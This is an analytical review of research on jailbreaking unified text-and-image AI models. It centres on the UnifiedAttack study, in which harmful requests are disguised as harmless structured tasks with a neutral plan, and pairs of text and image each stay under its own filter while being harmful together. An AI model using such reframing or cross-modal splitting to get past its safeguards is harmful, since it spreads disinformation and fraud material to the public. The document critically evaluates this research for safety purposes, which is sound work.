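# Whether consistency and planning across text and images make multimodal AI models easier to attack

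## What are cross-modal consistency and planning, and how could they be an attack surface?

A unified multimodal model is a single model, or a closely joined system, that both interprets and generates text and images. A user can ask it for assembly instructions with a drawing of each step, and the drawings should show what the text describes. Such systems are in everyday use. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* lists text and images as both inputs and outputs of the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

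A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. Cross-modal consistency is agreement between the content a model understands or produces in different modalities. Planning means writing or computing an outline of the answer before producing its text and images. Developers want both because they improve answers. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *UnifiedAttack* that both also make models easier to misuse, because a model that has started on a harmless-looking plan tends to finish it in text and images, even when the result is harmful.

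### How a request becomes text and an image

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts them one at a time, each from the ones before it. This is called autoregressive generation. Most image generators instead use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a description of the picture. Unified models combine the two abilities and differ mainly in how tightly they integrate them.

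In the loosest arrangement, a language model writes a description and passes it to a separate image generator, as ChatGPT did with DALL·E 3 in 2023. Only the description passes between them, so a person or a filter can read everything the generator receives. The language model can also refuse to write the description, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists such refusals among the system's safeguards. Some newer systems keep the two parts but replace the written description with the language model's internal numerical representations, which leaves no text between the parts for a filter to read. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) calls this design "shallow fusion" and gives OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image as examples.

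Other designs use a shared network to produce both text and images. Some, such as Chameleon and Emu3, represent images as tokens, which the model predicts much as it predicts words and a decoder then converts into pixels. Others, including the open model BAGEL, run text and images through one transformer (the standard network behind language models) but still generate images by diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as part of the model's own architecture, in contrast with the DALL·E 3 series.

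"Shared" is a matter of degree, though. Lavida-O, a model from Adobe and UCLA (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), has a branch of 8 billion parameters for understanding and a smaller one of 2.4 billion for generating images. Text and image tokens exchange information only in the first 16 of its 32 layers; after that, each kind attends only to its own. *DiFuse* (2026) observes that in most unified models, the representations used for understanding steer image generation, but the half-finished states of image generation rarely feed back into understanding. If that is right, harmful text can shape a picture much more easily than a half-drawn picture can shape the text. A finished picture can still influence the text, because the model can take it in as input on the next turn.

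### Where the plan sits and why users want it

Either arrangement can include a planning step. Lavida-O, for example, first generates a layout of bounding boxes, which are rectangles that specify what goes where, and then fills them in. Afterwards it can compare the image with the request and generate a new one if they do not match.

*Unified Thinker* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans in words and keeps the planner separate from the image generator. The planner, a language model that also reads images, writes a summary of what the user intends, a list of explicit constraints and an ordered set of sub-goals. The generator then makes the image from this plan. Commercial products also plan. According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the thinking mode of the Gemini 3 image models makes interim "thought images" to refine the composition before producing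 the final picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons, searches the web and can produce several images from one prompt.

So "the plan" may be a set of rectangles, a few paragraphs, a draft image or hidden reasoning. The results of an experiment on one of these do not necessarily apply to the others.

Planning helps users because many requests contain a problem that has to be solved before the answer can be drawn, such as how many objects there should be, what a scene will look like some hours later, or how a puzzle comes out. Zhou and colleagues have their planner solve these problems first, so that the generator receives only a description it can render. Consistency matters just as much to people making manuals, storyboards or advertising campaigns. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* advertises "consistency by design", with up to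 14 input images in one composition and a consistent likeness for up to five people. OpenAI promises similar consistency for characters, products and brand details across rounds of editing.

Models follow plans unevenly when they generate pictures. Zhou and colleagues note that when an outside planner directs a generator, even a correct plan can produce a wrong picture, because the planner has no information about what the generator can draw. Building the reasoning into the generator has drawbacks too, often lower image quality. An attack that depends on the picture following the plan would run into the same limits.

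### How developers guard these models and how researchers score attacks

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them harmlessly. OpenAI also trains the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to give what it calls safe completions, where the model changes a harmful request into a safe one and draws that instead.

Filters are separate from the model. An input filter checks the request, and an output filter can block generated text or images before the user sees them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes both. Language-model checks can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A second safety model then checks the input text and images, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. A system that answers in text and images may have a separate output filter for each. If each filter judges only its own half, an answer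 whose harm comes from the combination might pass both. The harmfulness gain is how much more harmful the text and image are together than the more harmful of the two is alone.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. An attack surface is all the features of a system through which an attacker can make it misbehave, including by jailbreaking it. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that adding modalities enlarges this surface, because weaknesses can lie in how the model handles each modality and in how it combines them. Of the 65 works they tabulate, 58 involve image or video inputs. Most of that research is therefore about pictures that attackers feed to a model, whereas the argument about coherence concerns pictures that the model makes.

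Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts whose output a judge counts as harmful under the study's own threshold. The judge is normally another AI model, because having people review thousands of outputs would be too expensive. The criteria for success vary a good deal between studies. Luo and colleagues have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 10 and count 4 or more as a success. In its Images 2.0 tests, OpenAI instead used the consensus of ten judgements on whether an image broke its policy.

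The attack success rate also depends on where in the system successes are counted. In OpenAI's test of the larger Images 2.5 model on deliberately difficult prompts, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of attempts, and 1.09% produced a violating image that reached the user. The success rate is about 1% if only the images that reached the user count, and about 23% if the blocked attempts count too. Two studies with very different success rates may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

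### The claim under test

The claim is that coherence itself, not just the presence of images, makes coordinated harmful output more likely. A test would keep the request, its wording and the filters fixed, and vary only how much the model plans its answer or keeps the text and images consistent. If the claim is true, harmful answers in which text and images work together should become more common as coherence increases.

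That chance is the product of two others:

P(coordinated harm) = P(the model gives in) × P(text and image work together, given that it gives in)

Coherence raises the second factor almost by definition, because a model whose pictures match its text will, when it fails, tend to fail in both. This is a real drawback, but it follows from the model's competence and doesn't require a new theory of attacks. Luo and colleagues make a stronger claim about the first factor. They hold that the "drive for logical coherence" can get a model past its safety training. (The "drive" is figurative and refers to a learned tendency to produce continuations that fit what is already there.) Most of the disagreement is about this stronger claim. A high success rate for text and images together cannot settle it, because either factor could have produced that rate.

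Both the attacker and the target model can plan, but the claim concerns only the target's planning. An attacker, whether a person or another AI model working for one, may split a goal into innocent-looking pieces or adjust each message to the last reply. This happens outside the target, so its success is not evidence about whether the target's own outlines are dangerous. In an intermediate case, the attacker's prompt instructs the target to write a plan before answering. The target writes the plan, but the attacker has decided that there should be one and roughly what shape it takes. Luo and colleagues test a case of this kind, so their results apply most directly to planning that a user demands, and less directly to Lavida-O's layouts or the thinking modes that Google and OpenAI build in.

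### Three explanations and what each predicts

An attack could produce harmful text and a matching harmful image in at least three ways.

*Coherence with earlier output leads to harm.* On this account, the model first writes an outline that contains nothing objectionable. The harmful detail appears only when it fills the outline in, and by then the text it has already written makes it more likely to continue than to refuse. If so, removing the plan while leaving the rest of the request unchanged should reduce the harm, as should breaking the link between the parts, for instance by replacing the plan with one for a different task. Other things being equal, models that keep their outputs more consistent with each other should produce more harmful output.

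*Safety training is uneven across modalities.* A model may have learned to refuse a request in words but not to refuse to draw the same thing. The loose design offers some protection, since the language model must first write a description of the picture and can refuse to. A shared network might produce the picture without first writing any text it was trained to refuse. If this explanation is right, a model should refuse a request in one modality and comply with it in the other. Its failures would then look inconsistent, with safe text beside an unsafe picture or the reverse. More safety training in the weaker modality should fix them, with no need to make the model less coherent.

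*An ordinary text jailbreak succeeds and an image comes with it.* Misleading wording gets the language part of the system to comply, as it might in a model that produces only text, and the system then draws what the text describes. The picture may make the result more harmful, but it doesn't help the jailbreak succeed, so the wording should work about as well with image generation switched off.

These can all be true at once, even of the same model. But they predict different results in a few simple comparisons, if everything else stays equal.

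| Comparison | If coherence carries harm forward | If safety training is uneven | If it is a text jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan or no plan | Less harm without the plan | Little change | Little change |
| Image or no image | Harmful text is rarer when no image has to match it | Harm in the weaker modality remains; switching images off helps only if that modality is images | Text is as harmful as before |
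| Model's own image or a foreign one, fed back in | More harm after its own image | Little difference if the content is the same | Little difference |

Adding a plan makes the answer longer and usually changes the prompt as well, so a fair test needs a comparison version with neutral text of similar length in place of the plan. Planning may also reduce harm, because a model that describes an image before drawing it has an extra chance to detect harmful content. If planning makes attacks easier in other ways, the two effects could cancel out and the test would show no difference.

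The image comparison is the most important one for judging whether the weakness is cross-modal. If the plan has an effect but the image does not, the weakness comes from coherence within text, and a text-only model would have it too.

A test of whether a model gives special weight to its own images must compare them with images from elsewhere that show the same thing, because a picture the model has just drawn will usually fit the conversation better than an unmatched one. If the matched images have the same effect, the model gives no special weight to its own. Agreement with the conversation could still matter, and testing that would require a further comparison with a picture of something unrelated.

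## Do matching text and images do more harm than either alone?

Coherence between text and images helps an attacker only if the combined answer does more harm than the text or images alone. If a harmful text is just as harmful without its picture, a model that produces both has failed in much the same way as a model that produces only text. But a diagram can supply a step that written instructions leave out, and a faked photograph can make a false claim more convincing. Many experiments on people have tested whether pictures make false claims more convincing, while the evidence on diagrams that complete dangerous instructions is mostly the judgement of AI models.

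### Measuring the harmfulness gain

With H for harm scored on a single scale, T for the text and I for the image, the harmfulness gain G is:

G = H(T, I) − max{H(T), H(I)}

In an invented example, someone wants to keep visitors away from a village fair, and a judge scores posts from 0 to 10 for how badly they could mislead people. One output filter checks the text and another checks the image, and each blocks anything scoring 5 or more.

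| Post | Text | Image | Pair | Gain | Two separate filters | One filter for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fair is off, the field has flooded", with a fake picture of the flooded field | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | Pass | Block |
| A forged council notice cancelling the fair, with the same picture | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1 | Block the text | Block |
| "Bring boots on Saturday", with the same picture | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Pass | Pass |

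In the first post, neither half reaches 5 but the pair scores 6, so the post gets past separate filters but would fail a joint one. The forged notice is the most harmful of the three but has the smallest gain, because its text alone would cause nearly all the harm. The advice about boots has the same gain as the first post but stays below the threshold. A large gain therefore doesn't mean that an answer is very harmful or that it will get past a filter. The gain can also be negative, for instance if a badly drawn picture reveals that the post is fake.

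### How UnifiedAttack selects its requests

Luo and colleagues built their benchmark UnifiedAttack, a fixed set of test requests, around this gain. They require the gain to be significant but don't specify a number. In their formal statement of the attack, each part must also stay below its own filter's threshold, as in the first post about the fair.

The benchmark has 495 requests in seven categories: 109 on hate speech, 97 on physical harm, 92 on disinformation, 69 on privacy, 64 on illegal activity, and 32 each on sexual content and political lobbying. Luo and colleagues took 403 of them from MM-SafetyBench, an older benchmark that checks models' text responses to prompts combining text and pictures. They wrote the 92 disinformation requests themselves. These ask for fabricated evidence to support a false story, such as forged documents, invented medical records or staged surveillance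 footage.

GPT-4o, a language model, screened the candidate requests before any target model answered them. It checked whether each task needed a picture, whether a picture would bring a tangible benefit (such as a clearer procedure or apparent proof), and whether current image generators could draw it. The screening removed requests that text alone could satisfy and those that called for intricate flowcharts or dense labels, which Luo and colleagues thought image generators could not produce reliably.

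This procedure selects requests for their expected gain but does not measure the gain. Measuring it would require generating the answers and scoring the text, the image and the pair separately. Luo and colleagues' judge model scores only the whole answer, based on how much real-world harm it could do, how easily someone could act on it, and whether the image adds much to the text. Because these criteria are combined into one score, an answer with sufficiently harmful text could count as a success even if its image were useless. The paper's success rates therefore don't show how much the images contributed.

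The benchmark also can't be used to estimate how common such requests are, because it contains only those that seemed to need a picture. Some of the selection choices are debatable too. Hate speech is the largest category, although a hateful message rarely needs a picture to be understood. The screening also left out labelled diagrams, which may be the pictures that would add most to written instructions.

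### Harm that depends on the request

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar idea and introduces Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 malicious requests. The paper distinguishes intrinsic safety, which is the safety of an output by itself, from contextual safety, which is its safety given what the user asked for. In the paper's example, an instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire sounds harmless until one knows that the request was about high-voltage equipment. Conversely, an innocent request for a picture of a medical rescue may produce one that is too gory to be acceptable in any context.

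Their automated judge uses two models. The first reads the request and writes a short summary of the harm the user seems to intend. The second then rates the output twice, once with this summary and once without it. An output counts as safe only if it passes both times.

The judge rated 36.0% of the edited images unsafe given the request, but only 17.8% when it saw the image alone. For generated text, the rates were nearly the same, at 21.7% and 20.6%. When Peng and colleagues repeated the test with a much larger judge model, it rated more of the edits unsafe both with the request (42.3%) and without it (26.1%), but the gap remained. Unlike harmful text, a harmful image often seems to be recognisable only alongside the request.

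Some of that gap may come from mistakes by the judge. It agreed with human annotators on about 93% of edits when it was given the intent, and on about 80% when it was not. Peng and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the task, because an edit that makes a person look slightly injured, for example, is hard to judge without the instruction behind it.

They also argue that contextual and intrinsic ratings catch different violations, because their errors seldom coincide. There were 163 contextual errors and 185 intrinsic ones, with 55 in common. But an error here is a case where the judge disagreed with the human annotators. These counts show that the judge makes different mistakes with and without the request, and are little evidence of whether the harms themselves differ.

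Contextual safety compares an output with the request, while harmfulness gain compares the parts of an output with each other. Each Uni-SafeBench task asks for either text or an image, never a coordinated pair. The difference between the two measures matters because a safety filter can read the request, but someone who comes across a fake news post sees only the post and has to get the context from the caption.

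### Does a picture make a false claim more convincing?

An experiment on people could measure the gain by showing one group the text, another the image and a third both. Most studies leave out the image-only group and compare text with text plus a picture, or a transcript with a video, which gives H(T, I) − H(T). This difference is the most the gain could be, because the larger of the two separate scores is at least H(T). So if adding the picture makes no difference, there is no gain in whatever the study measured.

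Some pictures illustrate a claim without offering evidence for it, like a photo of macadamia nuts next to a statement about which plants they are related to. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) summarise earlier work in which such pictures raised how true people judged a claim to be by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. This small effect appeared only when the same people judged some statements with pictures and others without. In their own experiments, pictures had no effect, while a credible source and repetition each made people believe a statement more. But Nadarevic and colleagues chose sample sizes that could detect moderate effects, so they may have missed one this small.

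Fabricated evidence is closer to the content requested in UnifiedAttack. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-made pictures and 20 true headlines with real pictures. Participants first rated how realistic each picture was and how strong it was as evidence for the headline, and later how much they believed the headline, from 0 to 10. Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence strength.

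These results are correlations between ratings made by the same person, and someone who is easily convinced may rate everything highly. Every headline also came with a picture, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would have believed the words alone. Telling participants which headlines were false limited the potential harm. Their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the more realistic pictures did not make the correction noticeably less effective.

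Direct comparisons with text have had mixed results. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on deepfakes, which are AI-made media that show people doing or saying things they never did. It cites an experiment in which a doctored photo with text was more credible than the text alone, and two studies in which photographs were no better than written stories at planting false memories. The researchers behind those two studies suggested that people process a story more deeply than a photograph.

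The topic seems to matter as well. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) gave 982 Americans false claims about the disappearance of flight MH370 and about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Participants found text, AI-made images and video equally credible for the flight claims. They found video more credible than text or images for the Ukraine claims, but the video was real footage presented in a false context. Making the AI images fit the story gave them no clear advantage. The data are from December 2023, however, and image generators have improved a great deal since then.

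### Video with speech

In several experiments, video did not have a larger effect than other formats, even though the audience sees and hears the person apparently saying the words. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, worked with a professional actor to make deepfakes of a politician and found them about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the videos persuaded more than 40% of a representative sample that a scandal had happened, and that the headlines and recordings were just as effective.

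Studies of less sophisticated fakes found similar results. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested home-made deepfakes in an experiment with 443 people. The deepfakes planted false memories of political scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than simple text. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart, 2025) found that misleadingly edited videos were no more credible than false text or images.

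Other experiments have found deepfakes more harmful than text. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fabricated scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos substantially damaged reputations, but the text-only fakes did not. This is hard to reconcile with Barari and colleagues' result, because they also studied scandals but found that deepfakes hurt attitudes towards the target about as much as other formats did. Of the 22 papers that Ching and colleagues reviewed, only six compared deepfakes with other formats. Four found no advantage for deepfakes, and two found them more vivid and more credible. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a cancer-prevention experiment in which a deepfake left people more misinformed than text did, but only after the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier false beliefs.

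The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 7,609 Americans watched political adverts or Covid-19 clips, read transcripts of them, or saw neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video, but according to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, video's advantage was only a third as large for changing attitudes and behaviour. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants by contrast found a deepfake of a politician unconvincing, yet it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician, which a study measuring only credibility would have missed.

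Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that warning people a video is fake does not remove its influence. In their first experiment, 175 people watched one of two videos. One was a deepfake of an official apparently admitting to a bribe, shown after a warning that it was fake. The other, the control, was a real video of the same scene in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether the official was guilty on a scale from −3 to +3, and the warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. Because the control video kept the pictures and removed the incriminating words, the difference may have come entirely from what the man said. Without a group that only read the confession, the experiment can't show that speech and pictures together did more harm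 than the words alone. Clark and Lewandowsky also caution that the fictional setting may have encouraged participants to treat the video as evidence.

There is less evidence on sharing. In the two experiments where participants found deepfakes more credible, Ching and colleagues report that greater credibility and vividness were associated with greater willingness to share. The researchers measured stated intentions, immediately after viewing. In the MIT News report, David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, raises the possibility that video also reaches more people than text because it catches their attention as they scroll. That would increase the total harm even if video were no more persuasive than text.

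Overall, pictures and video sometimes make disinformation more harmful, but the added harm is often small or undetectable. A successful text jailbreak would then already give an attacker most of what a matching pair offers for disinformation. This conclusion doesn't carry over to the rest of UnifiedAttack, because in most of these experiments the text already contains the whole false claim and the picture only supports it. A diagram may contain information that is missing from the text, so it could add much more harm, but none of these experiments tests whether such a diagram helps someone carry out a harmful task.

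### Misuse outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, false images usually appear with false text. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, note that visual disinformation tends to serve as evidence for a claim in the accompanying text, such as a social media post. Their examples include fabricated images of Donald Trump being arrested and of wildfires in parts of Los Angeles that had not burned. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes how verified social media accounts spread a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved financial markets. In March 2022, a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender. Clark and Lewandowsky call that incident a near miss, mainly because the video was too poorly made to fool many people.

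Disinformation of this kind doesn't require a unified model. The Zelensky video appeared months before the release of ChatGPT. Weikmann and colleagues describe a spike in AI-made images on X, some of them disinformation, after Midjourney released an improved version of its image generator in March 2023. A person can easily write a caption of a sentence or two for such an image, or ask a separate language model to do it. It isn't clear whether a single tool produced both the words and the picture in the Pentagon or wildfire cases.

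Guo and colleagues' experiment incidentally shows how well separate tools can work. They took Midjourney images that people had posted on Reddit and wrote false headlines to match. Participants gave these pairs an average belief rating of 4.14 out of 10, compared with 4.81 for true headlines with real photographs. Deception can also succeed without AI, as it did with the misused Ukraine footage.

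AI-made political media also isn't usually meant to deceive. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that only a fraction of the political deepfakes they studied were deceptive.

A unified model might be more useful for fraud. A scam aimed at one person could need a message, a document and several photographs that agree on names, dates and faces, and a single model could produce them all in one conversation. A fraudster could assemble the same material with separate tools, so a unified model would mainly reduce the time and skill needed, which matters more when there are thousands of targets than when there is one.

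## Can a model's own plan lead it into harmful text and images?

Luo and colleagues tested this in October 2026, using their UnifiedAttack requests on five models. The models gave harmful answers to between 24% and 44% of the requests without the attack, and to between 66% and 98% with it. But the attack changes several things about a request at once, and the paper reports results only for the combination, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the plan.

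### The attack and the argument behind it

The attack presents a harmful request as part of a harmless-looking task. It has the model write a neutral plan first, then the full text and a description of the image. An image generator then creates the image from that description.

According to Luo and colleagues, the reframing should get the request past input checks, which would reject it more often in its plain form. The plan should keep the model itself from refusing, because a refusal would fit badly after an outline it has already written. The model would then carry out the outline and describe a matching image.

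The argument is easier to test when written as probabilities. If x is the prompt, p the plan, t the text and d the description of the image, the chance of a given answer is:

P(p, t, d | x) = P(p | x) × P(t | x, p) × P(d | x, p, t)

This holds for any model that writes the parts in this order. The claim is about the middle factor. If x′ is the same prompt with the planning step taken out, Luo and colleagues need it to be true that:

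P(harmful t | x, p) > P(harmful t | x′)

The attack's success rate roughly estimates the left side. Estimating the right side would require running the reframed requests without a plan, and the paper doesn't report doing that.

Luo and colleagues also claim more than their results support. They write that coherence "forces" the model to carry out its plan, but about a third of GPT-4.1's answers to the attack fell short of their threshold for harm. A plan can therefore at most make harmful text more likely.

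### Results on five models

The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, and the open model BAGEL. The table gives the attack success rate over all 495 requests and the average severity score on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Success, baseline | Success, attack | Change in points | Severity, baseline | Severity, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.46% | 97.60% | +71.14 | 1.97 | 7.60 |
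| GPT-4.1 | 24.65% | 66.26% | +41.61 | 1.82 | 5.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 24.20% | 89.90% | +65.70 | 1.84 | 7.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.50% | 88.90% | +56.40 | 2.34 | 7.00 |
| BAGEL | 44.04% | 80.40% | +36.36 | 3.43 | 7.24 |

The baseline rates were already high but varied widely between categories. Without the attack, the models gave harmful answers to between 40% and 61% of the disinformation requests, but to no more than 14% of the hate speech requests. Some of the biggest increases were in categories with low baselines. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to one of the 64 requests about illegal activity without the attack and 49 with it. GPT-4o went from four to all 64.

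Sexual content was an exception on two of the five models. The attack lowered the success rate for these requests from 62.50% to 43.75% on GPT-4.1 and from 56.25% to 50.00% on BAGEL, and the average severity fell too. If planning reliably made a model more likely to complete whatever it had outlined, the attack should not have made these answers safer. Perhaps the planning step helped the two models detect the purpose of the request, or the harmless framing led to tamer answers. The drops could also be chance, because the category has only 32 requests and the differences amount to six answers on GPT-4.1 and two on BAGEL. On the other three models, the attack raised the success rate for sexual content by 41 to 69 percentage points.

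### What counted as a success

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. It gave refusals a zero and every other answer a single score that covered harm, practical usefulness and the contribution of the image. Luo and colleagues set the threshold for success at 4, which they define as clear, coordinated harmful intent and moderate practical usefulness.

The low threshold of 4 out of 10 probably doesn't explain the result on GPT-4o. Its answers averaged 7.60 overall, which means the successful ones averaged about 7.7, so a somewhat stricter threshold would probably still count most of them. This is less certain for GPT-4.1, whose successful answers could have averaged anywhere between 5.9 and 8.0. BAGEL succeeded less often than either Gemini model, but its successful answers averaged at least 8.0.

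A bigger problem is what the score measures. Luo and colleagues don't report the image's contribution separately. Their formal definition of the attack requires the output to get past a filter, but their scoring doesn't, so an answer with text blatant enough for any filter to block could still score 9 and count as a success.

The paper does not compare the judge's scores with human ratings, and other research suggests that such a comparison is necessary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels on 6,642 answers from open models to ordinary harmful requests and several kinds of jailbreak. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The same judge could be right 45% of the time on one model's answers and 58% on another's, and combining several judges did not solve the problem. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success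 rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

Those figures probably exaggerate how badly a judge would do on UnifiedAttack. Another automated judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge would get right. All the answers were text, and GPT-4o-mini was not one of the judges. Still, reviewers who read the answers found similar errors when OpenAI (2025) ran its jailbreak tests on its own and Anthropic's models. The automated grader often marked a response as harmful when the model had tactfully declined or redirected the request instead of refusing outright. A judge that starts by looking for a refusal, as GPT-4o-mini does here, may well make the same mistake.

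Random judging errors could not have produced the jump from 26% to 98%. A judge that guessed would give the baseline and the attack about the same rate, so noise tends to shrink a difference. A judge that treated the two kinds of answer differently could create one, and this judge might have done so. The attack produces structured answers with a plan, a full text and an image description, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which judges gave more weight to completeness and formatting than to safety. If some baseline answers came without an image, they would also have scored lower on the visual criterion. However, the harmless framing might mislead the judge as well as the target, in which case the attack's true success rate would be higher than the reported one. A few hundred human ratings, split between the two conditions, would show whether the judge overstates or understates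 the attack's effect.

GPT-4o also screened the candidate requests for the benchmark and was then one of the five models attacked, with the highest attack success rate. The screening favoured tasks that GPT-4o rated as worth illustrating and possible to draw, which may have made the set a little easier for it to answer fully. This can't account for much of its high attack success rate, because its baseline rate was similar to those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0.

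### How much of the effect is due to the plan?

Separating the plan from the reframing takes four conditions. Luo and colleagues report two of them, shown here for GPT-4o.

| | No plan | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Request not reframed | 26.46% | Not reported |
| Request reframed | Not reported | 97.60% |

The published results don't show how much the plan contributes, because they don't include the reframed request without a plan. If that request had succeeded 95% of the time, the plan would have added less than three points, and UnifiedAttack would be little more than an ordinary jailbreak. If it had succeeded only 40% of the time, the plan would have added nearly 58 points, which would be strong evidence for Luo and colleagues' explanation. The results also don't include a plan without reframing. That condition would be just as interesting, because a model that has to outline an openly harmful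 request might refuse more often.

The prompt also contains worked examples, which could have a separate effect. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that success rates rose steadily with the number of harmful examples in a prompt and that harmless examples lowered them. Isolating their effect as well would double the number of conditions to eight.

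Experiments like this are feasible at scale. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction (as ordinary text or as words inside an image). They tested all 16,320 resulting versions on 16 models. Because every aim appears in every combination, they could change one factor and hold the others fixed.

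Framing had the largest effect, with average success rates differing by more than 40 percentage points between the most and least effective framings of the same aims. One of the three framings that tended to work best presented the request as a structured task to complete, as UnifiedAttack also does. Pictures had a smaller effect. A picture relevant to the request raised success by 8 to 13 points over no picture, while a blank, random or unrelated one raised it by 2 points or less.

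So wording alone can produce differences about as large as the gains in UnifiedAttack, which ranged from 36 to 71 points. The comparison is loose, though, because the 40-point difference is between the best and worst framings, whereas Luo and colleagues compare their attack with a baseline. The effect of framing also varied between models, from about 9 points on GPT-5 to about 91 on one small open model. The models in *MMJailBench* received pictures but answered only in text.

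There is more specific evidence for two of the five targets, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In 2025, OpenAI tested several models on 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations that used common jailbreak techniques. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models, and even a light rewording was often enough to jailbreak them. The questions did not ask for images, and the techniques OpenAI describes mostly changed the wording or encoding of the request. Both models were therefore already weak against misleading wording, and one would expect a reframed request to work well against them with or without a plan.

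Until someone tests the reframed requests without a plan, it seems more likely that the attacks succeeded mainly because the requests were disguised, at least for the two OpenAI models. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require a new kind of weakness, and other experiments already support it. Luo and colleagues' explanation could still be right, since the reported rates would look the same if reframing worked only moderately well by itself and the plan added a lot.

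### Does the image play any part?

The paper also doesn't test the model when it writes only text, so its results can't show whether having to produce an image makes the model more likely to comply or whether the image is just a by-product of a text jailbreak.

The by-product explanation is more plausible because of how the attack produces its images. The model writes its plan, then its text, then a description of the picture for the image generator to use. The text and the picture may agree only because the model wrote a description that fits its earlier paragraphs. This requires consistency only within text, so a text-only model could do the same, and someone could paste its description into any image generator.

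The arrangement with GPT-4.1 must have been something like this, since the model's developer page, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1*, lists text as its only output and image generation as a tool it can call. GPT-4o is harder to classify because OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) announced a model that could generate any combination of text, audio and images, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o* lists only text as output for the version available to developers. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1* describes a separate model that developers can use, which takes text and images and returns images. Google makes a similar division. Its *Gemini 2.5 Flash* lists image generation as unsupported, while its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image* describes a related model that returns both text and images. Luo and colleagues say only that they tested "Gemini 2.5".

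These details matter because the paper presents its findings as a weakness of unified models. A language model that sends a written description to a separate image generator is an older, less integrated design, which ChatGPT used with DALL·E 3.

BAGEL is the one target that is clearly unified. According to *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), it has separate parameters for understanding and generation, but both use the same attention layers, which let each part of the output draw on what came before. BAGEL's image generation could therefore respond directly to a plan or a paragraph, without a written description in between. The model can also produce its own plan. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), which introduced BAGEL, reports results in which it writes intermediate thinking steps before its final output. Luo and colleagues' attack supplies the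 plan and still has the model write a description, so it makes little use of either feature.

BAGEL showed the smallest effect, at 36 points, though it might be expected to show the largest if close integration made the attack work. This is weak evidence, because BAGEL started from the highest baseline, which left it the least room to rise, and its safety training surely differs from that of the commercial models. A comparison within BAGEL would be more informative. Researchers could have it generate images from the description alone, then again with the plan and the full text in its context. If the second set were no more harmful than the first, the description alone would account for the harm.

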